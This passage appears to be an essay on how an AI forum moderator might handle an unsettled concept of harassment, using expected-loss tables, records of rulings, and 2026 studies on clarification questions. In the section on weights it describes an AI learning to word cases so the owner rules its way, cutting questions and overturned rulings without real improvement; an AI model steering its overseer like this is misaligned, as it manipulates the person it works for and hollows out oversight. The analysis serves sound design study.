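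Yudkowsky proposes combining the volitions of all humankind and acting where they cohere. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Preventing something should also require less agreement than bringing it about. So if most members of a group mildly favoured being able to question sellers freely, but the few sellers strongly opposed receiving sixty messages a day, the sellers might win.

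This gives minorities some protection, but Yudkowsky offers no scale for comparing the strength of one person's wish with another's. People might also still disagree if they knew more. Buyers and sellers, for example, might understand each other perfectly and still want different rules. An AI that combined their views would have to decide how much each group counted, and it couldn't work that out by extrapolating the owner's concept of harassment.

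## Leaving the revision to the people who hold the concept

Instead of extrapolating the forum owner's concept, an AI could leave the revision to the real owner and do the work around it. On the forum, this would go roughly as follows:

1. The AI rules by itself on posts that come out the same way under every plausible reading of *harassment*. It removes a threat and leaves up a question about compost.
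2. When the readings give different results, it marks the post as undecided and explains what the result depends on.
3. It drafts a few sharpenings, meaning ways of settling the undecided cases, and shows what each would have done to real posts.
4. The owner adopts a sharpening, writes a different one, rules on this post alone, or puts the matter off.

The third step is probably the most useful, because the owner can't state a better rule but can recognise bad results. Suppose the AI reports that counting crowds as harassment would have removed 40 more posts last year, including 31 complaints about sellers. Banning only posts that invite people to message someone would have removed six. Even if the owner has no opinion about which definition is better, they may have a strong opinion about whether those 31 complaints should have been removed.

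It also matters that the owner can rule on just one post. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that some judges deliberately decide cases narrowly, and that courts can decline to decide a live controversy, to avoid fixing a term's meaning too soon. The owner could likewise leave the seed complaint up without deciding whether a crowd can harass someone.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs people because "AI can only look backward". That seems too strong, since an AI can draft a rule that no moderator has thought of. But the draft becomes a rule only if the forum's owner adopts it.

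### Records that let people reopen a decision

A ruling isn't really provisional unless someone can find it again. For each one, the AI should keep:

- the post, with what it knew about the senders and the timing
- the verdict, and the reading it depended on if the readings disagreed
- who decided, and what the AI had suggested beforehand
- the exact question it asked and the order of the options
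- the owner's reason, if they gave one

If the owner later decides that crowds can harass people, the AI can find the rulings that depended on the opposite view and leave the rest alone. Structured labelling similarly lets people move a whole group of examples at once. A note of what the AI suggested also helps the owner find old rulings that were entirely their own, which they need to check whether the AI has shifted their standards.

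*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that already works from such a library. It finds past cases similar to a new post, and people change the policy by editing the labels and notes on those cases, without retraining the model. One motive for this design is that small changes in the wording of a written policy can alter decisions about the same post. The system suits an owner who can judge cases but can't write the rule. However, the owner depends on how the system measures similarity, which is a problem when a polite question from a crowd looks very much like any other.

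Reopening a decision should mostly help the people it went against. Under a revised concept, the AI could restore posts and withdraw warnings, but it would be unfair to send new warnings for posts that broke no rule when members wrote them.

### The seed complaint in numbers

Suppose the AI considers three readings of *harassment* when assessing the civil complaint about mislabelled seed packets, which ended by inviting everyone to ask the seller about the labels.

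| Reading | Weight | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact that would drive a reasonable person away, however many people send it | 0.5 | Goes |
| Only what one member personally does to another | 0.3 | Stays |
| What one member does to another, including sending a crowd after them | 0.2 | Goes |

Wrongly removing the complaint costs 10, because buyers lose a true warning. Wrongly leaving it up costs 4, because the seller gets more messages. Asking the owner costs 1 in time and attention. The expected losses are:

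- Remove: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- Leave up: (0.5 + 0.2) × 4 = 2.8
- Ask: 1

Removal is the worst option, even though the readings that favour it have 70 percent of the weight. An AI that followed only the likeliest reading would choose removal.

The decision to ask doesn't depend much on the exact weights. If p is the weight of the second reading, asking is best whenever 10p and 4(1 − p) are both more than 1, so whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.75. This helps because nobody could justify choosing 0.3 over 0.25. The choice between removing and leaving is much more sensitive to p, since it flips when p falls below about 0.29.

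All this assumes that the owner answers straight away. Suppose it is midnight and most of the messages will arrive before morning. Leaving the complaint up overnight does 3 units of harm if it should have been removed. The AI could instead hide the complaint, which does 2 units of harm if it should have stayed up and the AI restores it the next day.

| Action at midnight | Expected loss |
|---|---|
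| Leave it up and ask in the morning | 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 |
| Hide it and ask in the morning | 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Hide it and restore it if the author objects, when wronged authors always object | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| The same, when only half of wronged authors object | 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8 |

If appeals work perfectly, hiding the complaint is better than asking, even when the owner is awake. If half the authors never appeal, hiding it and then asking is better, because how reversible a measure is depends on how likely somebody is to reverse it. The AI could also leave the complaint alone and deliver the messages to the seller a few at a time, which does little harm on any of the three readings.

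In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this kind of calculation. A language model lists and weights what the user might want. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act afterwards, and asks only if the improvement is enough to justify asking. On simulated household tasks it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's hidden preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant sensibly asked less. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) got similarly good results from the same principle in tasks such as medical diagnosis and flight booking.

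Both methods treat the user as having an intention that an answer reveals. The forum owner may not have one yet.

### What the weights mean if no reading is correct yet

If nothing settles whether a crowd can harass someone, 0.3 can't be the probability that the second reading is correct. The most natural alternative is to treat it as the probability that the owner will decide to keep the post. "Wrongly removing" a post then means removing one that the owner would later decide to keep. The owner can test the prediction by checking whether about 30 percent of the posts with this weight end up staying.

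The AI influences the decision it predicts. Suppose it learns to describe such cases to the owner as "a crowd went after a pensioner", and the owner then chooses removal 95 percent of the time. The expected loss from removing falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the AI no longer needs to ask. If it had instead described them as "a customer warned other buyers", and the owner had kept 90 percent of them, the expected loss from leaving them up would be 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Either way, the AI would ask fewer questions and the owner would overturn fewer rulings. This would look like improvement, even though nothing had changed for buyers or sellers.

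There is good evidence that wording can have this effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the question people answered when comparing two options. Wording the question to steer them towards a particular way of judging produced better training data for a system that assumed people judged that way. This helped in a task with a known goal, but using the same technique on the forum would mean choosing the owner's concept for them.

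*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In one set of ratings used to study AI safety, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The paper recommends repeating questions later, rewording them and changing their order to find which answers are stable.

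The forum's AI could do the same. A buyer and a seller could each write a description of the case, and the owner could rule on each description, some days apart. If the owner removes the post under one description and keeps it under the other, the AI should record that the question is still open rather than average the two answers into a weight of 0.5. The AI's designers also shouldn't reward it for having few rulings overturned, since that would encourage it to ask leading questions.

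The weights could instead measure how well each reading fits the owner's past statements and rulings. The AI couldn't inflate those weights with clever wording, but the meaning of "wrongly" in the calculation would be unclear, because the owner may later adopt the reading with the least support. Weights based on predicted decisions are more useful, as long as someone other than the AI controls the wording.

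### Finding out where two understandings differ

Before the owner can choose between readings, somebody has to work out what separates them. *Alignment Games* has the most detailed account of how a person and an AI could do this. It describes each one's understanding of a concept, for a particular task, as a conceptual frame. The frame consists of the attributes they treat as relevant and the values they prefer for each, along with relations between attributes, constraints, goals, the importance of each element and a broader framing. Two frames can differ in seven ways, which might look like this on the forum:

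| Part of the frame | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|
| Attributes | The AI counts the senders, while the owner looks only at each message |
| Values | Both consider persistence, but the owner objects after five unanswered messages and the AI after two |
| Relations | The owner thinks politeness makes repetition more acceptable, and the AI treats the two separately |
| Constraints | The owner would never remove a true warning to buyers, but the AI would |
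| Goals | The owner wants fewer members to leave, and the AI wants fewer rude posts |
| Importance | Both care about buyers and sellers but rank them differently |
| Broader framing | The owner thinks of the forum as a club, and the AI treats it as a marketplace |

The framework then lists moves for repairing a mismatch at three levels. A move can change the information someone is working from ("these sixty messages arrived in one day"), change how they reason ("imagine opening the seller's inbox"), or edit the frame directly ("add the number of senders" or "put warnings to buyers first"). When nobody knows what the mismatch is, a move that helps locate it may be more useful than one meant to fix it. The exchange can stop once the remaining differences no longer matter for the task, so the owner and the AI don't have to agree about harassment in general.

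The framework lets both parties reach an interpretation that neither had at the start, which makes it more useful to someone with an unfinished concept than it first appears. It also suggests that systems make edits reversible and save successful repairs as "conceptual precedents". These precedents would fit well in the forum's records.

Some prompts meant to help people repair a concept are hard to tell apart from leading questions. "Imagine opening the seller's inbox" might help the concept's holder notice something they care about, or it might push them towards the seller's side. The AI could at least pair it with "imagine having bought the wrong seeds", so that the holder considers the buyer's side too.

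Nobody has yet shown that the method works. *Alignment Games* applies it to problems that users had reported with three existing systems, including a quiz generator that couldn't identify what to focus on. These reinterpretations don't establish that such a mismatch caused the problems or that the moves would have solved them. The paper calls for experiments on whether the method takes less effort than ordinary prompting and editing. It also warns that the frame an AI displays may not match what happens inside the model.

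### Whether models notice and ask

This arrangement fails if the AI doesn't notice that a case is undecided, or notices and decides it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but none asked for clarification more than about 5 percent of the time when answering. Giving them relevant documents made them ask even less.

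Those models are from the time of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, but newer ones have a similar habit. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with simulated users who each had one reading in mind, and both models mostly guessed which one. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. When the researchers told it to ask about anything ambiguous, this fell to 0.28, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation and accuracy fell from 63 to 60 percent. A prompt based on common mistakes in earlier conversations gave a better balance, raising the share of conversations without a wrong assumption or a wasted question from 32 to 39 percent.

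More thinking doesn't seem to fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked very few questions at higher effort settings, apparently because they used the extra effort to better answer the question they had assumed.

Models in real use do ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches about 35 percent of the time and clarifying a vague or incomplete request 13 percent of the time. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. People aren't an ideal standard either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following a partner's instructions rarely asked about ambiguous wording,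 while a language model did ask about an unclear phrase and offered both interpretations.

Most of this research concerns facts that the user could have supplied. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, is closer to the forum's problem. None of its models reliably identified the comments that people disagreed about. The best scored 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, less than 0.09 above a simple method based on which words occur. Some of the models were small classifiers, so leading language models might do better, but the result suggests that a post's wording is little help in predicting whether people will dispute it.

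An AI can also miss that a word has a special meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) discusses a contract that uses "Trademarks" only for the names on an attached list. A model that read the clause about reporting misuse, but not the definition, wrongly answered a question about a name that wasn't on the list. Nothing in the clause indicated the narrow meaning. The owner's remark that their idea of harassment isn't good enough works like such a definition, so the AI needs to see it, along with the rulings the owner regrets, whenever it judges a post.

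*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a practical way to catch some undecided cases. The model classifies each post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and the system sends the post back to people when the results differ. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the results may differ because the model is sensitive to trivial changes in wording, or agree because it makes the same error every time. The owner should therefore also check a random sample of the posts whose results agreed.

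### Too many questions

If the AI asked about every undecided post, the owner would soon turn the questions off, so it can ask about kinds of case instead. If forty posts depend on whether crowds can harass people, one question that settles them all imposes a burden of 1/40 of a unit per post. The question should include a few of the actual posts, because people often discover their criteria only by judging examples. If the expected loss from ruling without asking is below 1 unit, the burden of one question, the AI should rule without asking.

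A less obvious drawback of asking people questions is that they may then check the AI's answers less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all their stated requirements and two that each violated one of them. The people who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They accepted a faulty paragraph more often when it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

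Their recommendations were also better tailored to their preferences, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the questions alone. Still, an owner who has just answered a careful question about crowds might assume that the AI now understands crowds. To counter this, the AI could pick ten posts that the new rule affects and ask the owner to judge them before it shows its own verdicts.

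### When people who share a concept disagree

The forum may have ten moderators who all apply the same rule. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a group disagrees about a case. Let x be the probability that one person would judge that the rule allows the post, and x̄ the average of x across the group. The disagreement is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which is 0 if everyone is sure of the same answer and 1 if x̄ is one half.

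This number has two parts, one for people's indecision and one for differences between them. If five moderators are sure the complaint is allowed and five are sure it isn't, the score is 1, all from differences between people. If all ten are torn, the score is also 1, but all from indecision. Ten yes-or-no votes might split five to five in both cases.

Torn moderators may need more facts or a sharper rule. Moderators who are sure of opposite answers need to argue it out, or need someone with the authority to decide, who on this forum is the owner. The AI can show both camps the same sharpenings with the same consequences, and shouldn't adapt to each moderator privately. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that two parties can both say "fairness" and mean different things, and that an AI which gives in to a user's insistence hides the difference. If the AI agreed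 with buyers in one chat and sellers in another, nobody would find out that there was a disagreement to settle.

Keeping the rule vague may not broaden support for it. Dong and colleagues expected vaguer statements to win broader support in two large public discussions, but found no such relationship. This evidence is modest, because they measured vagueness in those discussions with simulated raters, whose scores they had compared with real people's in only one policy area. But it puts some of the burden of proof on people who defend vagueness as a way to avoid conflict.

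### Urgent and irreversible actions

When a case is urgent, the AI should usually take the mildest reversible step that stops the harm, tell the people affected, and ask afterwards. A reversible step will often be available, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. Claude classified those actions individually, however, so the estimate could miss harm that builds up over several steps. On the forum, the AI can restore a hidden post, but it can't unsend a message telling a member that they harassed someone, so it should hold back that message even when it hides the post.

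Some decisions have no reversible option. Suppose a patient is dead by the brain criterion but not by the criterion their family accepts. If wrongly treating someone as dead counts as a loss of 10,000 on the scale used for the seed complaint, even a weight of 0.001 on the family's criterion gives an expected loss of 10. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, because someone else may die without a transplant. Asking the holders of the concept doesn't help much, since they are a whole society that has been arguing about it for decades. A hospital's AI should follow the current legal criteria, including any exemption the family can use, and tell the doctors about the doubt rather than settle the question with its own weights.

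### When present verdicts should stand

The AI should follow present verdicts by default when every plausible reading agrees with them and the owner hasn't said that they distrust rulings of that kind. It should also follow them when the owner hasn't answered, no reversible measure is available and it has to decide. If the owner never replies about the seed complaint, for example, the AI should leave it up, because members know that the owner leaves civil complaints alone and wrote their posts with that in mind. Leaving it up also has a slightly lower expected loss than removing it, though that depends on loss estimates the owner might not accept.

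The default is much weaker when the concept's owner has already called such rulings mistakes, or when the ruling does serious harm to someone who can't appeal. A psychiatric hospital in 1973 couldn't have justified a damaging entry in a patient's record just by pointing out that the manual was still under discussion. In such cases the AI should hold off on ruling if it can, and otherwise pass the decision to a person who will be accountable for it.

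A default can also become permanent because nobody answers the question. The AI should therefore raise an unanswered question again after a fixed time, perhaps a month, and report how many posts now depend on the answer. An owner who ignored the question at first may be more willing to answer it when it affects sixty complaints instead of one.
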